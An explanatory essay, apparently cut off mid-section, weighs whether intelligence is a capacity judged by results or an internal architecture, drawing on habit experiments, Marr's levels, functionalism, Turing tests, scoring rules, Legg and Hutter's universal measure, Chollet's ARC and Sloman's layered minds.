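# Is intelligence an internal architecture or a capacity judged by its results?

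## What the two views disagree about

In ordinary use, intelligence is the ability to learn, reason and solve problems, and people apply the word to humans, other animals and computer programs. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have never agreed on a definition. One long-running disagreement is over whether the word should refer to what a system achieves or to how it works internally. On the capacity view, a system is intelligent to the extent that it achieves certain results across situations, whatever produces them, much as an engine is anything that turns other energy into motion. On the architecture view, intelligence is, or is best understood as, a certain way of organising internal parts and processes. The disagreement affects how researchers test artificial intelligence (AI) and how much anyone should trust a good test score.

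In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) had 90 people play 200 rounds of a game in which they chose between two abstract pictures. Each picture led to its own coin box seven times in ten and to the other picture's box the rest of the time, and a box might or might not pay out. A player can do well by learning where each picture tends to lead, comparing the likely outcomes and picking the better one. A player can also do well by keeping a rough tally of how often each picture has paid and following it, without knowing where either picture leads. If one player of each kind earned exactly the same amount, the two views would disagree about whether they were equally intelligent.

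Gillan and colleagues then told their players that one of the two coin containers was full, so any more coins of that colour would be worthless. They also stopped showing the results of choices, so nobody could discover the change by trial and error. A player who compares outcomes should now stop paying a cent for nothing, while one who only keeps a tally should carry on, because the tally hasn't changed. The people whose earlier choices showed more comparing of outcomes adjusted more.

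A defender of the capacity view can accept that the two players were equal over one range of situations and unequal over a wider one, since the full container is just one more situation to score. A defender of the architecture view will reply that the difference was there through all 200 rounds and the container only exposed it. Keeping a tally can still be a sensible way to play. According to *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, stored values take little computation to use but are inflexible, while planning with a model of the surroundings is flexible but takes more computation. If the container never fills, the tally-keeper earns the same coins with less work. The same animal can also switch from one method to the other. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* reports that animals with moderate training at pressing a lever for food respond less once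 the food loses its value, but after very long training they keep pressing regardless. Some versions of the architecture view come close to implying that practice made the animals less intelligent in this behaviour, which would be an odd conclusion.

### Three questions in one

Much of the disagreement over such cases comes from treating three questions as one: what the word "intelligence" should mean, what explains intelligent behaviour, and how best to predict what a system will do next.

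What "intelligence" means is partly a matter of choice. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use "intelligent" for anything that does the work of intelligence. They don't object to others using the word differently elsewhere, writing that "words are just words." Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, instead define "True Intelligence" by six components, including a set of built-in directives and a layer that coordinates the rest. They complain that performance-based definitions give researchers no guidance about what to build. That is a fair reason to want a different definition, but it isn't evidence that a system without the six components would fail at anything.

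What counts as an explanation is less a matter of choice. In *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* (2000), the philosopher Robert Cummins points out that sailors predicted the tides from tables for centuries without understanding them, and that Newton's explanation did not improve the predictions. He also recalls Molière's joke about doctors who said that opium puts people to sleep because it has the power to put people to sleep. If "intelligent" means only "gets good results", then explaining good results by intelligence is circular in the same way, and a better explanation requires looking inside the system.

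Tide tables show that people can predict something without understanding it. Cummins also points out that physicists understand a falling leaf but have no hope of predicting its path. In the coin game, an observer could have predicted well from a record of past choices until the container filled, but would then have needed to know how each player had been choosing.

So one can consistently hold that intelligence means a capacity judged by its results and that architecture explains that capacity. Someone with this mixed view would call the two coin players equally intelligent over the rounds in which they earned the same, but would explain each player's earnings differently. Many supposed refutations of the capacity view are arguments that it explains little, which its defenders can often accept.

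### Capacities, mechanisms and parts

Behaviour is what a system does on some occasion, such as a boiler lighting at six this morning. A disposition is what something would do if certain conditions arose, whether or not they ever do. Cummins's example is salt, which is soluble even while it sits in a dry cupboard. A capacity is a more complex disposition, and in this debate it is always a disposition to succeed at something. A central-heating system, for example, has the capacity to hold a house at nineteen degrees through a mild autumn and a hard frost. The capacity view ties intelligence to capacities in this sense, so a single lucky answer is only weak evidence of intelligence.

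A mechanism is whatever produces the exercise of a capacity. In the house, a thermostat closes a circuit when the room cools, the boiler heats water, and a pump drives the water round the radiators. *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (2020) is concerned with capacities such as an insect's ability to find its way by keeping track of its own movements, or a person's ability to tell that a fruit is a lime. The architecture of a system is its parts, what each does, and how they pass information and control to one another. For the heating, this is roughly what the installer's wiring and pipe diagram shows. A module is a part with its own job that someone could change or remove while the others keep working much as before. The water is hardly a module, but the thermostat is one, since the owner can swap a dial for a digital one and the boiler will run as it always did.

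The claim that intelligence has parts is ambiguous. It can mean that the work consists of several jobs, or that the machine consists of components that do those jobs. On an assembly line, Cummins's first example, the jobs match the components because each station does one job. They don't match for a cook, whose ability to bake a cake breaks down into simpler abilities that all belong to the whole cook. Similarly, working out 27 times 32 on paper involves multiplying 2 by 7 and later adding 5 and 1, but as far as anyone knows, no component of the brain has the job of adding 5 and 1.

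Yudkowsky and Soares divide the work of intelligence into prediction, which is assigning high probability in advance to what is then observed, and steering, which is choosing actions that bring about some outcomes and not others. They explicitly deny that real AI systems have one clean module for each. They argue that good prediction requires steering. For example, a physicist who wants better predictions has to plan experiments, and has to change the plan partway through if the apparatus turns out to need stronger magnets.

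Writers on the architecture side often list learning, deliberation (working out and comparing the consequences of possible actions before acting) and motivation (whatever determines which outcomes the system pursues). The items on this list can be read as jobs the system does or as components inside it. A defender of the capacity view can accept most of them as jobs and ask only how well the system does them. Read as components, they are a claim about the system's internal structure, which needs evidence from inside the system. Much of the literature shifts between the two readings. Cummins cautions against stopping at the jobs, because analyzing them shows only one way a system could do the task, and there is no reason to think a particular system does it that way until somebody identifies the actual components that do each job.

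### Marr's three levels

In 1982 David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, drew a finer distinction between three levels of analysis, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies to current AI. The computational level concerns what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure and internal representations the system uses. The implementation level concerns how physical material carries out the procedure. For example, a cash register solves the problem of addition, which is why the order of the shopping makes no difference to the bill. Its algorithm may be to add the digits column by column and carry, and its implementation may use gears or transistors.

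Cummins describes two machines that agree at the top level and differ at the next. One multiplies by the method children learn at school, the other by repeated addition. Both give the right products, but only the second takes twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12. An observer can therefore tell them apart by timing them, but not by checking only their answers. Timing would not distinguish the second machine from a third one built to time its answers to mimic repeated addition.

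The capacity view corresponds roughly to Marr's computational level and the architecture view to his algorithmic one. Neither depends much on the material, so whether silicon could ever do what brain tissue does is a separate question. The match is only rough because knowing what problem a system is solving is more useful than having a list of its scores. Ku and colleagues give an example from McCoy and colleagues, who reasoned that language models, because they are trained to predict the next piece of a text, would do better when the right answer was a common string of words or figures, even on tasks where that should be irrelevant. McCoy and colleagues made this prediction without a table of past scores and without examining the network's internals. When they asked GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 and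 17 per cent of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in text.

It has become harder to infer a system's procedure from its results. Psychologists long treated certain patterns in human behaviour as evidence that the mind works by applying rules to symbols. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that neural networks, which have no such rules built in, now show similar patterns, and that this undermines much of that evidence.

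### Behaviourism and functionalism

The capacity view is not a form of functionalism, the best-known theory of mind of the past sixty years, though both seem to be about what a thing does. Subasioglu and Subasioglu conflate the two when they gloss functionalism as "what a system does". This obscures what the capacity and architecture views disagree about.

Behaviourism is the theory that ignores inner organisation. Logical behaviourists held that statements about the mind are equivalent to statements about dispositions to behave, so "Henry has a toothache" means that Henry tends to moan and rub his jaw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) explains why most philosophers gave this up. What a belief leads someone to do depends on what else that person believes and wants, so a statement about a belief can never be translated into one about behaviour without mentioning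 other mental states. A man who believes it will rain may leave his umbrella at home because he likes singing in the rain. A good actor can also produce all the signs of pain without feeling any.

Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, which includes its relations to other inner states as well as to stimulation and behaviour. Early functionalism took a computer as its model and described a mind by a table of entries of the form "if the system is in state S and receives input I, it moves to state S′ and produces output O". On this account, believing that it will rain is a state that leads to taking the umbrella when the system is also in the state of wanting to stay dry. Silicon could play that role as well as neurons could. This is called multiple realisation, where different kinds of mechanism perform the same function. But a system with the wrong inner states would lack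 the belief, however well it behaved.

Michael Pelczar writes in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* that most functionalists think internal wiring matters, and that a robot could match a person in every bodily disposition and still have no mind. The standard example is Ned Block's imagined machine that answers from a stored list. Pelczar belongs to a minority who think that only the relation between a brain's inputs and outputs matters. Mainstream functionalists are therefore closer to the architecture view on the role of inner organisation.

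The capacity view differs from behaviourism because it is only about intelligence and does not explain what beliefs or pains are. Someone who holds it can accept that intelligent systems have rich inner states, provided that intelligence does not require any particular set of them. A functionalist about belief could judge intelligence by results. Neither the capacity view nor the architecture view settles whether a system is conscious.

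### Turing's test

The most famous proposal for judging intelligence by its results is older than functionalism. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to discuss, with a game. In the original game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. Typing hides voice and appearance, and the interrogator can raise any subject, from sonnets to chess. Turing expected that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them after five minutes.

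That took about twenty-five years longer than he expected. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran five-minute games in which each judge talked with a person and a machine at once. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to play a humanlike character. The length of the game may matter. When Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) removed the time limit in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, the older GPT-4 fooled only one participant. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges who played in Finnish were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3, which is no better than chance.

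Jones and Bergen's results are a reason not to equate the Turing test with the capacity view. ELIZA, a simple conversation program from the 1960s, passed for human 23 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a far more capable system also used as a baseline, did so 21 per cent of the time. Passing for human is one result among many, and it depends heavily on whether the system is set up to imitate a person. The capacity view concerns results across situations, and a system could do well in nearly all of them and still be recognised as a machine within the first minute of conversation.

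Turing raised the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and he called it a very strong one. He replied that it need not trouble us if a machine plays the imitation game well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* interprets him as meaning that success gives good grounds for crediting a machine with intelligence like ours, while failure proves nothing. Turing also wanted, at least at first, to admit machines built largely by experiment, whose builders therefore could not satisfactorily describe how they worked. Ku and colleagues describe today's language models in much the same terms.

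## The case for judging intelligence by results

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book on the dangers of advanced AI, Yudkowsky and Soares refuse to define intelligence as a learning module, a deliberation module and "some gears that implement a spark of desire". Their main reason is that the systems that do the work of intelligence, which they say include the human brain, a chess program and the stock market, have very little in common inside. If they are right, any definition in terms of parts would leave out some of these systems.

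Yudkowsky and Soares also have a practical reason for judging intelligence by results. Another page of the supplement, *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, points out that humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over the past thirty years and chimpanzees have won none. Something about human brains explains this, and Yudkowsky and Soares think people can usefully name it before they understand it, just as people used fire before they understood combustion. A machine that did world-class research thousands of times faster than the best scientists would change the world just as much even if people denied it was "truly intelligent" because it worked so unlike a person.

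This is a good reason to have a word for the capacity, but it doesn't show that the capacity lacks a common mechanism. The comparison with fire, if anything, suggests that there is one, since chemists eventually found that ordinary fires share a mechanism, rapid oxidation. Someone who thinks intelligence is an internal architecture can hope for a similar discovery.

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering because both have a mathematical basis. They do not expect an intelligent system to have a separate part for each. The mathematics supports judging intelligence by results much more for prediction than for steering.

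### Scoring predictions

Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the obvious way to grade forecasts, a linear score that awards points in proportion to the probability given to whatever happens, rewards exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes there is an 80 per cent chance that the sky outside is blue and a 20 per cent chance that it is grey. Reporting those chances honestly earns 0.8 points on blue days and 0.2 on grey days, which averages 0.68. (Their page mistakenly gives 0.64, which leaves out the grey days.) Claiming to be certain of blue earns a full point on blue days and nothing on grey days, which averages 0.80.

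The usual remedy is to score by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If the true chance is p and the forecaster reports q, the average loss (so lower is better) is

−[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

With p at 0.8, the average penalty is 0.53 for reporting 70 per cent, 0.50 for 80 per cent and 0.54 for 90 per cent. The penalty for claiming certainty is unbounded, because one day in five the forecaster will have given no chance to what happened. Setting the derivative to zero gives q = p for any p, so the honest report always has the lowest average penalty. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. AI developers train language models with the logarithmic rule, scoring them on the probability they gave to the next piece of text.

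Even the honest forecaster loses 0.50 on average, because the weather is uncertain. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) identifies this unavoidable loss with the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. A worse forecaster's extra loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For the forecaster who says 90 per cent, it is about 0.04. We can therefore separate how hard the question was from how badly someone answered it, without examining how they reached the answer.

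*Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) lists squared error, also known as the Brier score, alongside the logarithm as a rule that rewards honesty. In the same example, the forecaster's average squared error is 0.16 for reporting 80 per cent, 0.17 for 90 per cent and 0.20 for certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the logarithm because it gives the same total however one divides up a question. Suppose someone gives blue sky 80 per cent and, if the sky is blue, dry ground 90 per cent, and both turn out true. The logarithmic losses are 0.22 and 0.11. Their total, 0.33, equals the loss on a single forecast of 72 per cent for "blue and dry". With squared error, the separate losses add up to 0.05, but the loss on the combined forecast is 0.08.

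McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* offers another argument, building on a proof that Shuford, Albert and Massengill gave half a century earlier. When there are three or more possible outcomes, the logarithmic rule is the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Under squared error, a forecaster's score also depends on how she divided the remaining probability among the other outcomes.

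Yudkowsky and Soares slightly overstate the case when they conclude that there is, roughly speaking, "only one really good way" to score a predictor. Suppose two forecasters each make ten forecasts and are wrong once, but one gives her favourite a 99 per cent chance every time and the other gives hers 75 per cent. The cautious forecaster does better under the logarithmic rule, with an average loss of 0.40 against 0.47, while the confident one does better under squared error, with 0.10 against 0.11. The rules differ over how heavily to penalise a confident mistake, and accuracy alone doesn't settle that. But under both rules, forecasters get the best average score by giving the true chances. So the more important claim, that good predictors with the same information will converge on the same predictions, doesn't depend on which rule one picks.

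They also claim that any useful anticipation can be expressed as probabilities. The logarithmic rule can't establish this because it assumes it. As *Updating by minimizing expected inaccuracy* (2020) points out, if the numbers didn't have to add up to one, a person who gave full confidence to every possibility would outscore everyone else. Squared error does provide an argument, because for any set of numbers that breaks the laws of probability, some set that obeys them is more accurate whatever happens. *Scoring rules* objects that this proof fails if one changes the exponent from 2 to 2.01 or 1.99.

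### Steering and the choice of goal

Steering is harder to score because people want different things. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, Alice likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, while Bob has the opposite tastes. If each of them ends up with a pineapple pizza, Bob has steered well and Alice badly, but nobody could tell this from the pizzas alone.

They support the point with a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns choices between gambles, where a gamble is a set of outcomes with a known chance of each, and it has four conditions:

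- Completeness: of any two gambles, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: a chooser who prefers A to B also prefers any gamble containing A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

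Anyone who meets all four conditions chooses as if maximising the average value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. To find Alice's, we can give pepperoni 1 and pineapple 0. If she is indifferent between a plain pizza and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of pepperoni and a 40 per cent chance of pineapple, plain gets 0.6. Her choices fix these numbers except for the scale's zero point and the size of its units, which we can choose freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

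Bob can meet the same four conditions with the 1 and the 0 swapped. The conditions only require a person's preferences to be consistent with one another, and any ranking of outcomes can be consistent. This is why the theorem allows any goal, and why Yudkowsky and Soares expect excellent predictors to agree while excellent steerers may aim for entirely different outcomes.

They add that a chooser who doesn't fit the theorem must be inefficient, which roughly means spending resources for nothing or passing up free ones. Someone who preferred plain pizza to pepperoni, pepperoni to pineapple and pineapple to plain would pay a cent for each swap and end up with the pizza she started with, three cents poorer. Their own example is Aesop's fox, who wastes energy leaping for grapes and then decides they are sour. If he later refuses to pay a rabbit a small sum to fetch them, he either shouldn't have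 jumped or should have paid.

They say the theorem shows that an efficient agent has both probabilistic beliefs and a utility function, but von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage derived beliefs and utilities together in 1954, from a longer list of conditions. The conditions are also open to dispute. For example, someone may have no preference between two very different careers without being exactly indifferent, and it isn't obvious that this leaves her worse off.

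The main difficulty for the capacity view is that nobody can grade how well something steers without first settling on a goal. An observer who can pick any goal can make every object look competent. A stone, for example, does very well if the goal is to stay where it is.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoid this difficulty by having the environment supply the goal. After reviewing dozens of earlier definitions, they concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) places this among the definitions closest to a consensus.

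In their set-up an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one example the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, earning a reward when it is right. Always guessing one head is the best strategy if the coins are fair, but an agent that keeps count could do better if they are biased. The set-up leaves open how either side works inside. The measure is

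Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which can be any rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action based on everything that has happened so far. μ is an environment, and Σ means adding up over all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed general-purpose computer called the reference machine. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.

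Some weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. A person who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58 as the next number. If simple environments carry more weight, agents that reason in this way will score better on average.

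The measure uses expected reward, so luck doesn't raise a player's score. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Whoever answers "Yes" gets the note, so by the thirteenth note any sensible player is answering "Yes". Unknown to the player, the man will shoot anyone who says "Yes" to the thirteenth. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern may say "No" and survive, but that doesn't make him more intelligent than the sensible player.

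They then rank some simple agents, with one that acts at random near the bottom. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, ranks below a crude learner that keeps statistics on which action has brought the most reward after each observation. Deep Blue gets a very high reward at chess but can do nothing else, and chess has a small weight because it is a fairly complex environment. A learner that remembers its last two steps ranks higher still, because it can learn, for example, to alternate between two actions when that brings more reward.

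An agent that looks two rewards ahead scores higher still. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward every turn, while climbing gives nothing on that turn but leads to about sixteen times the resting reward on the way down. An agent that considers only the next reward never chooses to climb. Writers who see intelligence as an internal architecture include memory and planning in its definition. In Legg and Hutter's measure, these abilities raise an agent's score only because they bring in more reward, and an agent that got as much reward without them would score as highly.

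Legg and Hutter also don't consider how much computing an agent uses when judging its intelligence. They argue that if a rat had human-level abilities, nobody would call it more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. How quickly an agent learns from experience does count, because a slow learner misses rewards while it is learning.

When the goal is supplied from outside, an agent that didn't care about the reward would score badly however skilfully it pursued something else, just as Bob would do badly in a contest to obtain pepperoni. Legg and Hutter accept something close to this. They write that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but that its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. This reply fits agents with no goals better than agents with goals of their own.

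### Which environments count most

A toy case with only three environments brings out what the weights do.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Third | 5 | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Multiplying each reward by its weight and adding the results gives A 0.256 and B 0.241, so A wins even though B does better in two of the three environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects to giving simple environments so much weight. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. But if the weights on infinitely many environments add up to a finite total, a finite number of environments must carry nearly all of it. This does not explain why the simple ones should be favoured. *A Decision Theoretic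 Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) agrees with linking intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another, so complexity depends on the machine. If a different machine gave all three environments a complexity of 3, each would have a weight of 1/8, and B would win by 0.263 to 0.163.

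Legg and Hutter point out that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running a translator program, so changing the machine adds at most the translator's length to a description. But even a 20-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of a million. They concede that changing the machine can change the ranking of agents, but expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines used are simple.

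In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. They start with any behaviour that a program could carry out, such as doing nothing, and construct an environment that runs normally while the agent sticks to that behaviour but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. They then construct a reference machine that gives this environment far more weight than all the others together. With such a machine, an agent that does nothing can score as close to the maximum as one likes. They can also choose a machine on which AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on the original machine, scores almost zero. They conclude that intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense is "entirely subjective".

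Leike and Hutter agree with the objection that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a good test of naturalness. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how short a program they need to imitate one another, and found that the calculation has no stable solution. Requiring a short translator to and from some agreed machine leaves the problem of choosing that machine. Leike and Hutter also estimate that the machine that favours doing nothing isn't very complicated. For a margin of one in a thousand, about ten bits are enough to translate in one direction, so requiring simplicity might not exclude it.

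Prediction suffers much less from this. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that, for a predictor that weights hypotheses by program length, changing the machine adds only a limited number of mistakes, at least when the sequence follows a computable rule. Such a predictor gets feedback on every mistake, whereas an agent that never leaves its routine may never learn what it has missed. The limit on extra mistakes can still be large. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proposes averaging over all the machines, which partly answers which one is natural, but only for prediction.

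Judging intelligence by results requires weights, which means deciding which situations matter. Without weights, one agent could be called more intelligent than another only if it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that this never happens when every computable environment counts, because for any agent, some environment rewards exactly what it does and punishes the alternatives. I think this rules out a single absolute scale, but the capacity view still works for any reasonable range of situations that people agree on. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 report, uses the measure in this modest way, as a reason to treat human-level AI and superintelligence as regions of one continuum without exact thresholds.

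The measure is also impossible to calculate, because no program can compute K(μ) for every environment. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) therefore treats the measure as hypothetical. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition and a test are different things. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. If they had defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could have built a patterned sequence that passed them all.

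For a practical test, Legg and Hutter suggest generating environments at random, running the agent in each, and replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure that also counts running time. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test already does this for sequence puzzles. It gives "a, d, g, j, _" a complexity of 9 and "c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, _" a complexity of 14, and people find the more complex puzzles harder. The C-Test covers only passive prediction. Legg and Hutter admit that they don't know how well a human would score on their full measure.

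### Coelho Mollo's four features

A defender of the capacity view can also give up measuring intelligence with a single number. Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, looks for a notion of intelligence that psychologists, animal researchers and AI researchers could share. He wants it to favour no species, origin (living or artificial) or mechanism. It should also capture something that "cognition" and "rationality" don't already cover, and stay reasonably close to how scientists talk.

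He finds that existing definitions agree more than people suppose, and draws four features from them. A system is intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough, general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive. General behaviour is appropriate in various circumstances, and flexible behaviour changes appropriately in new or uncertain ones. Goal-directed behaviour is appropriate to goals the system plausibly has. Adaptive behaviour changes appropriately in light of the system's past.

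He offers this as a working guide to recognising intelligence, like a list of symptoms, so a few strange exceptions don't refute it. It excludes a program that only recognises objects in pictures. It also excludes Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo, each of which he considers rational within one game but not intelligent. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether bacteria or plants qualify. But he insists on a threshold, because calling every living thing slightly intelligent would add nothing to calling it cognitive.

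Coelho Mollo starts by requiring a good definition of intelligence to be neutral about mechanisms, which leads almost directly to a behavioural account. Someone who thinks intelligence is a particular organisation of parts won't accept that requirement in advance. Coelho Mollo partly allows for this, since he says later evidence could overturn it. His use of "plausibly" raises another difficulty, because deciding which goals a system plausibly has may require knowing something about how it works.

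He separates the question of what intelligence is from the question of what produces it. He thinks a good part of the explanation for highly general and flexible behaviour is that the system stores information about its surroundings in pieces it can reuse and recombine. Simpler structures, such as map-like ones, may be enough for more limited kinds of intelligence.

Other writers have more trouble separating the two questions. In *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023) set out to define intelligence purely by inputs and outputs, but then list learning, knowledge and reasoning as its components. They compare systems' logical reasoning by looking at their world models, the information each system holds about how actions affect things. The better reasoner is the one whose model has more correct causal relationships after subtracting the incorrect ones.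 A tester who saw only inputs and outputs could only estimate that number, because counting the relationships requires looking inside the system.

### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, also from their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares advise readers considering generality to ask how much something learns instead of how much it knows. In their example, Alice and Beth have each moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual trips, but Beth will do better when she has to drive somewhere new or avoid traffic. Yudkowsky and Soares have no formal theory of this difference, but one could detect it from results alone by sending both women to enough unfamiliar addresses.

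Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, thinks results are not enough. With unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited practice, he argues, developers can buy any level of skill at a given task without the system being able to cope with anything new. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

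and the measure averages this over a chosen range of tasks and over the courses of training that lead to success. Value is how much the person doing the measuring cares about the task. Priors are what the system already had built in that was relevant, and experience is the relevant new information it received while learning.

Chollet measures the last three quantities by the lengths of programs. If the shortest adequate solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, and someone who already had the untrained system would need only 800 more bits to write it, the system's priors for that task are 0.2. He measures experience similarly, by adding up how much the new data shortens the remaining description at each step of training. Suppose two systems reach the same skill, both with priors of 0.2 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. The one that needed experience of 0.3 gets a ratio of 1, and the one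 that needed 0.8 gets 0.5.

Generalisation difficulty measures how far the simplest solution to the training examples falls short of what the test requires. In Chollet's example, the point −0.75 on a line is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule, that positive numbers are true, fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right. Handling uncertain future cases can therefore require a longer program than fitting past examples does.

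This measure depends on more than results. Two systems could behave identically on every test after training and still get different scores, because one started with the answers built in and the other learned them. Similarly, a student's exam mark in June shows what she can do, but judging how well she learns also requires knowing what she knew in September and how much teaching she had. A defender of the capacity view can treat training as part of the test conditions, since it comes from outside the system. Built-in knowledge is harder to treat that way, because Chollet's formula calculates it from the system's initial program and memory. Even so, the formula depends only on how much relevant information they contain, and any arrangement of parts that learned equally efficiently from the same starting point would score the same.

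Chollet concedes that measuring built-in knowledge fully would be impractical, and recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), applies this advice. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule and construct the missing grid for a new example. The tasks assume only what developmental psychologists think humans are born with, such as a basic grasp of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. Chollet kept 200 of the tasks private so that developers couldn't prepare for them. In practice, ARC scores results and relies on the novelty of its tasks to limit the advantage of prior knowledge.

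He also rejects Legg and Hutter's aim of measuring all intelligence on one scale. People navigate well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four, so human intelligence is specialised. He therefore thinks tests should be explicitly limited to human tasks. Some such choice looks unavoidable, given what Leike and Hutter proved about reference machines.

It is less clear whether efficiency should be called intelligence. One of the speakers in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we ordinarily mean by the word. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) considers a language model that reliably answers a certain kind of problem and is then frozen so that it can never learn again. By that paper's definition, the model is still intelligent within its domain,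 and learning efficiency is a separate dimension. On Chollet's account, the model has only skill, and any intelligence belongs to the process that trained it.

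## The case for intelligence as an organisation of parts

Chollet's measure depends on how a system acquired its skill as well as on the skill itself. Proponents of the architecture view go further and ask how the system is put together. Luc Beaudoin (2026), in *Beyond "Is AI Intelligent?"*, writes that some people treat intelligence as something a system either has or lacks, some as a quantity such as IQ, and some as a profile of separate abilities. He finds all of these useful. For example, a doctor deciding whether a patient can consent to treatment needs a yes or a no. But he thinks none of them explains how a system produces intelligent behaviour, and he proposes that intelligence is "a property of information-processing architectures".

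Three detailed proposals show what such an architecture might contain. Beaudoin builds on the philosopher Aaron Sloman's work to describe human-like minds. The AI researcher Yann LeCun proposes a design for a machine, and Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, proposes a theory of the brain.

### Sloman's layers

Sloman supervised Beaudoin's doctorate at the University of Birmingham. From at least 1984, he argued that researchers should explore the "space of possible minds", meaning all the ways people, other animals and machines could process information. Beaudoin's longer essay, *If Intelligence Isn't Binary, What Is It?*, belongs to that tradition but covers only what human-like intelligence requires. Beaudoin's account starts with three layers.

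The reactive layer links situations to responses fairly directly, as when someone doing her tax return jerks her hand away from a hot mug. She uses the deliberative layer, which Beaudoin calls management, to weigh up options such as finishing the return tonight or leaving it until the weekend. The self-monitoring layer, or meta-management, evaluates and redirects management, for example when she realises that she has checked the same receipt four times to avoid a harder page.

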